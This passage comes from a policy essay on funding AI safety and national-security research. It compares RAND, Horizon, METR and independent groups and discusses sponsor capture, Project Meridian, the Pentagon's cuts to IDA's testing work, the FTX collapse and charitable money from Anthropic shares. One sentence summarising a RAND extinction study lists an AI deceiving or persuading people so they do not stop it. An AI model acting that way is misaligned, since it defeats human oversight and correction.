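| Could it help someone make a nuclear weapon? | A great deal, because the correct answers are secret |
| Could a foreign state steal a model's weights? | Some. RAND published its 2024 study of this openly |
| What is China's military doing with AI? | A great deal, though Chinese-language public sources help |
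| What should an AI law require of companies? | Little or none |

Resolution and Redwood study alignment and AI control, which require almost no classified information. The licensing plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND sent to congressional staff in 2023 didn't need much either. The case for paying for cleared researchers is strongest for nuclear risks and for work on foreign governments, which suit RAND's history but poorly match most safety groups' skills. For the middle rows, a sensible compromise is to publish the general method and leave the secret details to a few cleared people.

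### RAND's fellows and Horizon's

Donors can also train people who will then work inside government. An agency can request clearances for its own staff and for people on loan to it, so the organization that trained them doesn't need a facility clearance.

RAND's fellowship began with Open Philanthropy's April 2023 gift. According to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, the program accepted everyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Fellows typically stayed six months, full-time or part-time, and could renew for up to three years. US stipends ranged from $40,000 to $200,000.

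Fellows worked on the center's own research and could spend up to one day a week on projects for RAND's clients. Those projects gave some fellows a chance to do classified work and so to get a clearance. RAND could then offer them a longer job. It advertised fixed-term posts at Secret level for AI policy scientists in Washington, and in the same listing it cited its alumni's later careers to attract applicants. RAND doesn't seem to have published cohort sizes or a count of where fellows went next, so a donor can't easily work out the cost per trained person.

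The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has supported since it started in 2022, publishes more figures. It places experts on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Before Horizon took on this work, Open Philanthropy ran a similar fellowship itself, with a first class of 15. Horizon had 27 fellows in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). In a job advertisement, Horizon counted more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026, its largest cohort. The Longterm Wiki also gives a larger figure of 150 people, which covers all of Horizon's programs.

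The 2027 program shows how long this route takes. Applications closed on August 30, 2026, and Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows train part-time from January to March and find a host in April and May, and most start work in the summer. They serve for 12 months and can renew once. Junior fellows serve for six months and can go only to think tanks. A separate program places experienced people in executive agencies as quickly as possible.

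Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's call, lists past hosts including the Commerce and State departments, the Pentagon research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It gives a base salary of $130,000 for a standard fellow, plus $20,000 in stipends and up to $3,000 for moving. Excluding Horizon's recruiting and training costs, a cohort of 35 would cost about $5.3 million for a year at that rate, slightly less than Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND.

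According to the same call, over 90% of Horizon's alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship, including at the State Department and the Department of War. The figure is impressive but hard to interpret, because it includes think tank jobs, it comes from Horizon, and people who apply for such a fellowship already want to work in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation from when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, offers better evidence of the program's effect. Founders Pledge staff interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. A few interviews with satisfied fellows are weak evidence, and Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, but nobody has published even that much about RAND's fellows.

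The two programs suit different aims. RAND works closely with its fellows and gets research from them, while Horizon's fellows take direction from their hosts. A Horizon donor pays to put knowledgeable people in government offices but has no say over what they work on. Politicians have still objected to donor-paid staff.

### Working with cleared officials

An independent group without clearances can still help officials who have them. Much of this help goes through two government AI institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. The American center's duties include unclassified tests of whether AI models threaten national security, and it can consult defense and intelligence agencies about the results.

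The simplest arrangement is to separate the test from its most dangerous questions. A group writes and publishes the software, the scoring method and harmless practice questions. Officials then add secret questions and run the test on their own computers. METR has moved its testing from its own platform to Inspect, open-source software that Britain's AI Security Institute built and published. The institute could therefore run a METR test with its own secret questions without telling METR what they were. However, the group may get very little feedback. If its test misses the kind of attack that worries intelligence officers most, they may only be able to tell it that the results weren't useful.

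Independent groups can get some of the information they lack from people who work on national security. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Ben Carroll, who leads the British institute's work with national security partners, as a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an independent group. He can't share secrets with the other fellows, but he probably knows which public questions are worth their time.

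CAST takes part-time staff, so a researcher could also do classified work through RAND and unclassified work for a safety group, as long as both employers agree and she keeps the two apart. Part 117 provides for self-employed consultants, and DCSA decides whether they need their own facility clearance. Either arrangement would give a small group a colleague who understands the classified side of a problem, without the group having to build a secure room or replace its foreign staff.

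## Who decides what is studied and published

A researcher who splits her week between RAND and a safety group works under two sets of rules about what she may study and when she may publish. The rules depend on who funds the work and how. The table compares four common arrangements.

| | Task at a RAND FFRDC | Donor-funded project at RAND | Restricted grant to a think tank | General support for an independent group |
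|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | The sponsor, usually after talking to the center | RAND, if the gift is discretionary. RAND and the donor, if it pays for an agreed project | The think tank proposes it and the donor agrees | The group's leaders |
| Who assigns staff | RAND | RAND | The think tank, though the grant may name a lead researcher | The group's leaders |
| Who reviews the draft | RAND's reviewers, then the sponsor | RAND's reviewers | The think tank | Anyone the group asks |
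| Who can delay publication | RAND or the sponsor | RAND | The think tank, and the donor if the terms allow it | The group's leaders |
| Who owns the result | RAND usually keeps the copyright, and the government may use the work freely | RAND | The think tank, often under an open license | The group |

The sponsor's power over publication comes mainly from the contract. Defense contracts normally bar the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's approval, though fundamental research is exempt.

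RAND promises that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it. Its donor-funded reports usually carry a notice that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. The notice doesn't mention who chooses the research questions, but RAND describes much of CAST's work as independently initiated, implying that RAND chose those questions itself.

Think tank grants vary more. Large foundations that set rules on publication often require it. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, generally asks recipients of project grants to release the finished work under a license that lets anyone reuse it.

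### What a sponsor can hold back

The Army once delayed publication of a RAND study of how the government had planned for the occupation of Iraq. The researchers spent about 18 months on the study and delivered their report in the summer of 2005. They wrote an unclassified version as well as a secret one because they hoped to publish. The draft criticized nearly every organization involved in the planning, and the Army kept it from the public. When the New York Times reported this in February 2008, an Army official said the analysts had taken a broader view than the Army wanted. RAND published a version that year under the title *After Saddam*.

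The Army didn't need to change the study's findings to make it less useful. By 2008, after a three-year delay, most of the decisions it could have improved had already been made. A delay that long would do even more harm to AI research, where a test result can be out of date within months. A donor who funds work outside the FFRDCs avoids this risk unless the researchers need classified information.

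### Project Meridian

In September 2026 the Pentagon set the topic, deadline and leadership of a study before it had selected a partner organization for it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to study the technology that American forces will need in future wars, and gave it 120 days, until January 28, 2027. He named three co-directors: Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla; Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hegseth told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in a memo to commission the study through a partner organization, without naming one. The Pentagon then selected MITRE, according to Defense Daily's *Tech Execs, Former Defense Officials Picked For Pentagon’s Project Meridian*.

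The memo is four paragraphs long, and Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, found little in it beyond a decree that the United States must "dominate" new ways of fighting. Hegseth asked which weapons and technologies would achieve this and how to start developing, testing and fielding them. He did not ask whether some would be too dangerous to field, or how commanders would keep control of weapons that run on AI. MITRE's staff could raise those subjects, but they would be stretching the assignment, much as RAND's researchers did with Iraq.

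A Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the study's analysis and recommendations, would evaluate everything that outsiders contributed, and would apply safeguards against conflicts of interest. The NPR story, published by WXXI News as *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026), also reports that the study looks 10 to 20 years ahead. MITRE says the outside experts will meet regularly to inform its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*. MITRE also invited the public to send unclassified views until November 12, which was the only public way for a safety group to contribute.

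MITRE probably did not choose the experts. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* includes a Pentagon photograph of what the department called the full board's first meeting, on October 1, a day after Hegseth's announcement. MITRE could hardly have recruited a board in a day. The members include technology executives, several senior defense officials from the first Trump administration and a former head of Army Futures Command.

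The safeguards matter because two of the co-directors run companies that could sell the Pentagon whatever the study recommends. SpaceX won more than $8 billion of defense contracts in 2026, by NPR's count, and Anduril makes military drones. A criminal law stops federal employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, but it does not cover contractors, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether Musk and Luckey are employees or contractors. If they are contractors, MITRE's own rules have to provide most of the protection against conflicts of interest. One former Pentagon official whom NPR interviewed was less worried, noting that Congress can reject a panel's advice and that advising is very different from writing the requirement for a weapon and then bidding to build it.

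On November 2 three watchdog groups sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and Michael, but not MITRE. Their case depends on who controls the study. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires an agency that sets up a committee of outside advisers to publish a charter, balance the membership and open its meetings and records to the public, with some exceptions. A panel that a contractor sets up and runs can fall outside the act. A federal appeals court held in *Byrd v. EPA* (1999) that the act did not cover a group of scientists a contractor had assembled for the Environmental Protection Agency, even though the agency had influenced the selection.

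The Pentagon would therefore benefit if MITRE were really in charge. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the department's leaders created Meridian and direct it. According to Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO told reporters that the Pentagon was trying to present the study as a contractor's service, though the memo does not describe it that way. The facts look worse for the Pentagon than those in *Byrd*, because Hegseth announced the co-directors himself.

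Judge Amy Berman Jackson had not decided the case by late November. On November 23 she ordered the Pentagon to preserve Meridian's records, including those MITRE holds, and called the committee's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public". She was concerned that the court had not seen MITRE's rules for keeping documents, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

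The Pentagon has promised a public report with a classified annex. Government officials, not MITRE, decide what is classified, so the sponsor also decides how much of the analysis outsiders can check. The public part may still give some idea of MITRE's independence. If it recommends against something that SpaceX or Anduril sells, or calls for limits on autonomous weapons, MITRE probably did control the analysis. A report that recommends more drones and satellites would be harder to interpret, because a neutral panel might recommend them too.

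### RAND studies that doubted the danger

RAND has much more freedom with donors' money. Two of its studies reached conclusions that a donor worried about AI might not have wanted.

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton and two colleagues published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had asked 12 teams of three people to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks, and experts then scored how workable the plans were. The plans from the teams with chatbots were not significantly better. The chatbots produced some worrying answers, but these mostly repeated what anyone could find online.

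The result surprised people who had read the project's interim report three months earlier, which described chatbots giving guidance that could help someone plan an attack. Newspapers covered that report as a warning, and Matheny had given lawmakers the same warning in April 2023. His own researchers then tested the claim and could not find the effect, and RAND published their result.

The study was too small to rule out that a chatbot was quite useful to the planners. A simple comparison of eight plans with four would reliably detect only a difference of nearly two standard deviations, about the gap between the average heights of men and women. The study also tested models from 2023 and did not measure how close they were to being useful. In 2025 RAND published a paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who argued that newer models already increased the risk of biological weapons. RAND therefore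 has no single position on the question, as one would expect if its researchers are free to disagree.

The second study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it on nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet, and found that killing everyone would be very hard in each case. Vermeer explained in *Scientific American* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

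RAND researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintenance, and the ability to deceive or persuade people so that they did not stop it. They could not rule out that a future system would have all four. A donor who accepts the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement would probably find the study too dismissive, while someone who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction might be surprised that RAND took it so seriously.

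It is unclear how much of Open Philanthropy's money, if any, paid for either study. RAND's description of CAST does not identify which donors funded which studies, and Open Philanthropy's records of its discretionary gifts list programs rather than individual reports.

Whether a safety donor should regard such studies as a loss depends on the gift's purpose. If the donor wanted arguments for regulation, the biological study was a setback, because opponents of regulation can easily cite it without mentioning its small size.

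If the donor wanted officials to believe RAND's warnings, the two studies are part of what it paid for. Suppose, as an invented example, that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real. If an advocacy group would warn about the danger 95% of the time when it is real and 90% of the time when it is not, the group's warning should raise her estimate only to about 21%. If RAND would warn 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, RAND's warning should raise her estimate to 50%. RAND can have this effect only if it sometimes publishes the opposite conclusion and officials have seen it do so.

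The donor also learns from a negative result. If chatbots gave little help with biological weapons in 2023, money for that problem might have done more good elsewhere or in measuring later models. Coefficient Giving funds far more AI work outside RAND than inside it, so an honest negative result could be more useful to it than another report that confirms its views.

Two studies don't prove that donors have no effect on RAND. Outsiders can't count the drafts that researchers abandoned. Donors could also have influenced which subjects RAND studied without influencing its conclusions. A small group of philosophers, engineers and donors considered extinction from AI long before the Pentagon did, and RAND's usual clients probably would not have commissioned a study of it in 2025.

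### How donors shape independent groups

An independent group's founder usually has more formal control than anyone at RAND. She can drop a project or publish a blog post without waiting for a sponsor's approval. But she has to think about the next grant. If one donor provides 90% of her budget, she will read that donor's published priorities before planning the next year's work, so the donor can influence what she studies without giving instructions.

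Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how this works. MIRI, in Berkeley, studied the mathematical theory behind alignment. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had outside experts examine its papers, came away with strong reservations about the research, and gave $500,000, much less than it might have. The next year it awarded $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had very favorably reviewed MIRI's work on how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI kept control of its agenda throughout, but its staff could see which line of work had impressed the donor. Scientists who live on government grants face the same pressure, though they can usually apply to more than one agency.

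Donors can also ask for a formal role. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It gave RAND a larger sum but did not get a board seat, and there is no sign that it asked for one.

The power to decline a topic is harder to see, because a group that never gets a grant has nothing to publish. In one public case, Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger announced in 2024 that Good Ventures would stop funding several lines of work, including research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Groups studying that question had not broken the terms of their grants, but they had to look for other funders. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy and two other funders offered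 new money for the subject. Without other donors, the field would have shrunk because Moskovitz and Tuna had changed their minds about what to support.

A donor can also influence research openly by announcing what it wants to fund. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them. Any researcher could see the list and argue with it, so this influence is easier to judge than a private hint. But it still tempts groups to describe their work in the donor's terms, and makes it harder to get funding for a good idea that fits none of the 21 areas.

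A large host can come under pressure too. In 2017 the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, parted with its Open Markets team after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European antitrust fine on Google. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. The New York Times reported that Schmidt had complained to Anne-Marie Slaughter, who ran the think tank. Slaughter denied that funders had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct. Outsiders could not easily tell which account was right. New America's rules gave Google no say over publication, but a written rule could not have settled the dispute.

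Groups that test AI models also depend on the companies that give them access. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which limits their financial influence. But when it published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had seen confidential information, a right METR's donors did not have. A company with this right can delay publication, as the Army did with the Iraq study, though METR can tell readers about the condition and refuse to sign the next agreement. Donors who want such groups to publish freely should read these access agreements as closely as their own grant letters.

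## What dependence on one payer does

A written agreement gives OpenAI the right to approve a METR report, so METR can tell readers that OpenAI's staff approved it. Much of a payer's influence is harder to see. Researchers know who decides on next year's money and can guess what that person hopes to read, so they may shift their questions or findings to suit. When the payer is a government agency, this is called sponsor capture. Much the same can happen to a group that depends on one foundation's grants. In both cases, the payer can also stop funding the work.

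### How research bends without instructions

Suppose a RAND researcher's Air Force project ends in September and she needs new work to cover her salary. She could propose a study of how to get an AI targeting system into service sooner, or a study of whether the Air Force should buy the system at all. Nobody has told her to avoid the second, but she expects it to be harder to sell, so she proposes the first. When the results disappoint, she writes that the system "faces challenges", although she would tell a friend that it doesn't work. Her manager has to get the contract renewed, so he sends her to the next briefing instead of a blunter colleague, who finds another job after a few years.

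Nobody in this story has lied or given an improper order. Reviewers could catch a mistake in her calculations, and a good one might object to the soft wording, but they can't review the study she never proposed. RAND's peer review therefore protects much better against error than against the funder's influence.

At an independent safety group, the same incentives have the opposite effect. Staff who depend on a donor worried about AI have good reason to look for new dangers and less reason to check whether a known one has become less serious. A team that repeatedly finds no danger in its tests may wonder whether its grant will last.

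Payers also differ in how much they want bad news. The pilots who will fly with a weapon need to know if it fails, even when the office buying it would rather not hear. Coefficient Giving can also use an honest negative result, so a group that exaggerates to please it may be misjudging what it wants.

### What researchers have measured

The best data come from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of drug and device studies by who paid for them. Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled these comparisons in a 2017 review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results than studies with other funding, and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-funded studies would.

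The company-funded studies looked no worse on the usual measures of quality and did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The bias probably enters earlier, when a company chooses to compare its drug with a weak rival, or later, when it decides which results to publish. The invented RAND researcher likewise made her most important choice before she had any data.

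The effect can be much larger where the payer has more at stake and the method leaves more room for judgment. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Neither payer resembles the Air Force, which doesn't sell the thing it asks RAND to study. Central banks are a closer comparison. They create money to buy bonds when they want to stimulate an economy, and a 2021 paper by Brian Fabo and colleagues compares 54 studies of whether this works. Central banks' own researchers found larger effects on output and inflation than academics did, and described them more favorably. Those who reported larger effects on output also tended to have better careers afterwards. The last finding is close to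 a direct observation of the incentive, although central bankers may also have better data or models.

The evidence is thinner for think tanks. In 2022, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas found that many leading institutions that analyze nuclear weapons policy took money from companies or governments with an interest in those weapons. People they interviewed described censoring themselves. A group at the London School of Economics surveyed about 200 academics who had done contract research for the British government, and many reported pressure to make their reports more welcome. The survey also found limits to that pressure, including the researchers' concern for their reputations. Neither study gives an estimate comparable to the 27% from medicine, partly because there is no agreed definition of a "favorable" finding about deterrence or AI.

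The medical figure therefore should not be applied to RAND or Redwood, but it does show how hard a bias can be to notice. Donors and officials usually read one report at a time, so they would not see a shift from 50 favorable results in 100 to 64.

### The Viet Cong interviews

RAND's best-known case of this problem dates from the Vietnam War. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to know who made up the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, and why they fought. RAND sent the political scientists Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell to Saigon, where their team interviewed prisoners and defectors. The team found disciplined men who thought they were finishing the war of independence against France. After hearing the team's briefing, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, reportedly remarked that if the findings were right, the United States was fighting on the wrong side.

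Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on Soviet civil defense, then took over the project. He turned to how bombing affected the guerrillas' morale, which mattered a great deal to the Air Force, RAND's oldest sponsor. Gouré reported that air and artillery attacks were wearing the Viet Cong down, and that villagers who came under fire often blamed the guerrillas for attracting it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara liked the findings and enlarged the project, which eventually collected about 2,400 interviews.

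The histories of the project describe no order telling Gouré what to find. Mai Elliott, a former interviewer, recounts the project in *RAND in Southeast Asia*, which RAND published in 2010. The Zasloffs later remembered Gouré saying, before doing the work, that when the Air Force paid the bill the answer was always bombing. This is one couple's memory of a conversation, and he may have been joking.

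The interviews did contain what Gouré quoted. Prisoners talked about their fear of aircraft, and some defectors gave it as a reason for leaving. But Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, read the same transcripts and concluded that the enemy would not break. The two men disagreed about which passages mattered, and prisoners' answers to their captors were weak evidence for either conclusion. Senior officials paid more attention to Gouré's version, which supported what they were already doing.

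RAND took Gouré off the project in 1967. By then the number of American troops in Vietnam had grown from about 23,000 to almost half a million. Nobody can say how much his briefings contributed to the escalation, since President Johnson had many other reasons for it. In 1969 Kellen and five RAND colleagues, including Daniel Ellsberg, publicly called for the United States to withdraw.

RAND's size eventually helped, because it had kept the transcripts and employed someone else who could read them and dispute Gouré's conclusions, which a group of twelve people would probably not have had. But this took more than two years, and RAND's size had also brought in the Air Force contract that made Gouré's question attractive.

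### The Pentagon ends IDA's testing work

A government payer can withdraw support within days. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). Congress had created that office in 1983 to independently assess whether weapons work. Hegseth called some of its functions redundant, cut its civilian staff to 30 and gave contracting officers seven days to end its support from outside staff. The office could ask for some of that support back after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

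IDA had supplied much of the office's technical analysis. On June 2 it received a notice ending all its tasks there, CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Norton Schwartz, the retired Air Force general who ran IDA, told staff the next day that the loss "impacts all of IDA" and that it could not keep its current staffing. IDA had considered such an outcome an "unlikely event". By the end of that week it had decided to shrink but had not yet dismissed anyone.

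Sources disagree about how large the office had been.

| Source | Civilians before the cut | Civilians after |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 118 | 30 |
| Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) | 82 | 30 |
| GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), table of authorized posts | 89 | 30 |
| Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing GAO's slides | 126 | 30 |

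Some of these counts may include vacant posts or staff on loan from the military services, which would explain part of the gap. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorized civilian posts, so it had begun to grow again.

It is hard to tell how badly this hurt IDA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that the cut affected between 100 and 200 contract staff across IDA, MITRE and others. IDA has counted about 1,200 regular employees, so even if all of those contract staff had been IDA's, it would have lost no more than a sixth of its people. That is a serious cut, but IDA still had its work for other Pentagon offices, the National Security Agency and the White House.

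The sponsoring agreement did little to slow this down. Federal rules require each agreement to provide for an orderly ending, but Hegseth ended the tasks that one office was buying from IDA's research center, not the center itself. An FFRDC has strong legal protection against being abolished but much weaker protection against losing its paid work.

The stoppage also hurt the Pentagon. IDA managed the testing office's data, and GAO found that access to it was disrupted for about two months. The office's remaining staff had to cover weapons they knew little about, and they told GAO that flaws were now more likely to reach troops undocumented. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office, including for contracts with FFRDCs. A research center that loses one government payer can sometimes get support from another part of government.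 But GAO also raised the idea of a Pentagon-owned data store, which would make the office easier to run without IDA.

The testing office existed to report problems that the military services might prefer to keep quiet. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, said people saw it as a "truth-teller". Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, described the motive he suspected as "No testers, no failures". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued its work but thought some trimming might make sense, which is closer to Hegseth's stated reason. Although the memo contains no criticism of any IDA finding, other research centers could reasonably conclude that candor about weapons had become riskier, which would be enough to make their staff more careful.

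### RAND's layoffs and the canceled fellowships

RAND laid off 192 people that autumn, roughly a tenth of its workforce, Casuso (2025) reported on October 24 in *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*. The 73 laid off in Santa Monica held 43 different job titles, among them policy analysts, social scientists and engineers. RAND called the decision "difficult but necessary" and said it was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier.

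RAND's accounts only weakly support the obvious explanation, that federal cuts caused the layoffs. Its income from contracts and grants was almost the same in fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, which ended three weeks before the news, and its spending of federal awards rose slightly. RAND may have expected worse in 2026, or it may have hired more people than flat contract income could pay for as costs rose. Donations had soared, but money promised for AI research can't pay a health economist's salary. RAND has not said whether the layoffs touched CAST.

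RAND had also hired a lobbying firm, Mercury Public Affairs, to work on "issues related to homeland security research". Bryan Lanza, one of Mercury's early lobbyists on the account, had advised Trump's 2024 campaign. Legis1 reports that the contract ended on May 1, 2026 with no visible policy result and no replacement firm, but its other details conflict. It dates Mercury's registration to November 2025 but lists payments from the second quarter of that year, and those payments add up to $400,000, not the $538,000 it gives as the total. Lobbying firms have to register within 45 days of starting work, so the work probably began in spring 2025, when the Trump administration was ending contracts across government to cut costs.

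In 2025 RAND also published a list of savings its FFRDCs had found for the government. According to the list, the homeland security center had reviewed more than $50 billion in claims and recommended at least $4 billion in savings. Any contractor might advertise such results, but the list shows which findings RAND thought its payer would want to see, and it could influence a researcher choosing her next project.

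The clearest public statement of what the Pentagon wants from outside institutions concerns a much smaller matter, fellowships for senior officers. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), which Hegseth signed on February 27, ended 93 of them at 22 institutions. The New York Times' *Pentagon to cut ties with top universities and think tanks* named seven think tanks, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Brookings Institution, but the decision is narrower than that headline. Only 15 of the 93 fellowships were at those seven think tanks. Georgetown, where CSET is based, lost six. RAND, MITRE and IDA are not on the list, and the memo doesn't mention research contracts.

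In *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell*, Parnell said the canceled programs no longer met the department's standards for "rigor, realism, and mission relevance". The memo came with a list of 21 possible replacements, mostly universities, and the criteria for choosing them, which included intellectual freedom and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". An institution that hopes to host officers will almost certainly notice the second criterion, and could limit its public criticism without the Pentagon asking it to.

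The outlook for the large research centers had improved a little by the summer. Hegseth had ordered a review of the Pentagon's research system, which covers almost 90 laboratories and centers, including the FFRDCs. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* reports that the evidence did not support closing or merging them. The officials who wrote the review also oversee those centers, so they had some reason to reach that conclusion. But their finding makes the Pentagon less likely to abandon the FFRDC model, even if it keeps cutting individual tasks.

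### The FTX collapse

Independent groups had their own funding shock in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had become one of the largest funders of work on long-term risks. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September, some of it for AI safety. On November 10 its staff resigned, warning that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

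Groups that had already received FTX's money also risked losing it. Under US law, the people winding up a bankrupt company can in some circumstances demand the return of gifts it made in the two years before the bankruptcy, even from a charity that took them in good faith. Effective Ventures agreed to give back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's lawyers also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received about $6.5 million. For a small group, having to return a grant can be worse than losing a contract, because it may already have spent the money on salaries. When the Pentagon stopped IDA's tasks, it still owed IDA for work already done.

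Open Philanthropy invited stranded groups to apply for funding and made its grant to the Center for AI Safety in the same few weeks. The rescue kept useful work going but left more of the field relying on one remaining large donor. That donor, Moskovitz, had just become poorer, because his fortune came from Facebook shares and Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost nearly two-thirds of its market value in 2022. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mainly supports global health, but cut this to $350 million after its available assets fell. Fraud and falling share prices therefore shrank the two biggest sources of money for AI safety in the same year.

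Coefficient Giving is very unlikely to run out of money now. Forbes India estimated in late 2025 that Moskovitz had about $11 billion and that Good Ventures held about $10 billion more. If they kept giving at their fiscal 2025 pace of just over $600 million a year, that would last more than thirty years even without growth. The likelier danger is that the funders change their minds, as Good Ventures did in 2024 when it stopped supporting some groups. Coefficient Giving has been recruiting other donors, who promised more than $200 million in 2025. But much of that went to funds for reducing lead poisoning and promoting economic growth, and Coefficient Giving still relied mainly on Moskovitz and his wife for AI safety funding.

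### Money from AI company shares

That could change soon. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, or $112 billion at the offering price. Together these promises come to about nine times what Forbes India counted for Moskovitz and Tuna. Many of the company's 5,300 employees will also have shares to give, and Anthropic matches their donations with stock.

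The story repeats Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger has projected roughly $40 billion a year if OpenAI also goes public. Stan describes that figure as a modeled projection, not a commitment. If donors spent 1% of the $37 billion on AI safety, they would add almost as much as Coefficient Giving gave to the field in 2025.

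The money could arrive late or go elsewhere. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth. Many donors will prefer global health or animal welfare, and at least one Anthropic founder planned to give to a federal savings program for children.

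The money that does arrive will come largely from companies whose products the safety groups study. A donor who holds $200 million of one AI company's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year would start by granting $10 million. If the shares then fell as far as Meta's did in 2022, she would grant less than $4 million the following year. A serious AI accident is one of the events most likely to cause such a fall, and it is also when governments would most want independent experts to explain what went wrong.

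Testing Anthropic's models on grants from Anthropic shareholders is much more like running a drug trial paid for by the manufacturer than like doing a RAND study for the Air Force. The medical evidence on funding and findings applies most directly here, though still imperfectly, since many of these shareholders want the company's weaknesses exposed and some joined it out of concern about AI risk. But a group funded this way has an awkward interest in the share price of the company it tests.

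Donors can cheaply reduce a group's exposure to share prices. A charity or donor-advised fund can usually sell donated shares without paying capital gains tax and diversify the proceeds. Once a group has three years of funding in its bank account, a crash can't take it away. A pledge to give shares later leaves the group exposed to the share price until the donor acts. The Coefficient Giving founders' stake in Anthropic, worth about $500 million in late 2025 and probably much more now, is held in a nonprofit vehicle, which commits any gain to charity but doesn't protect the stake from a fall in the share price.

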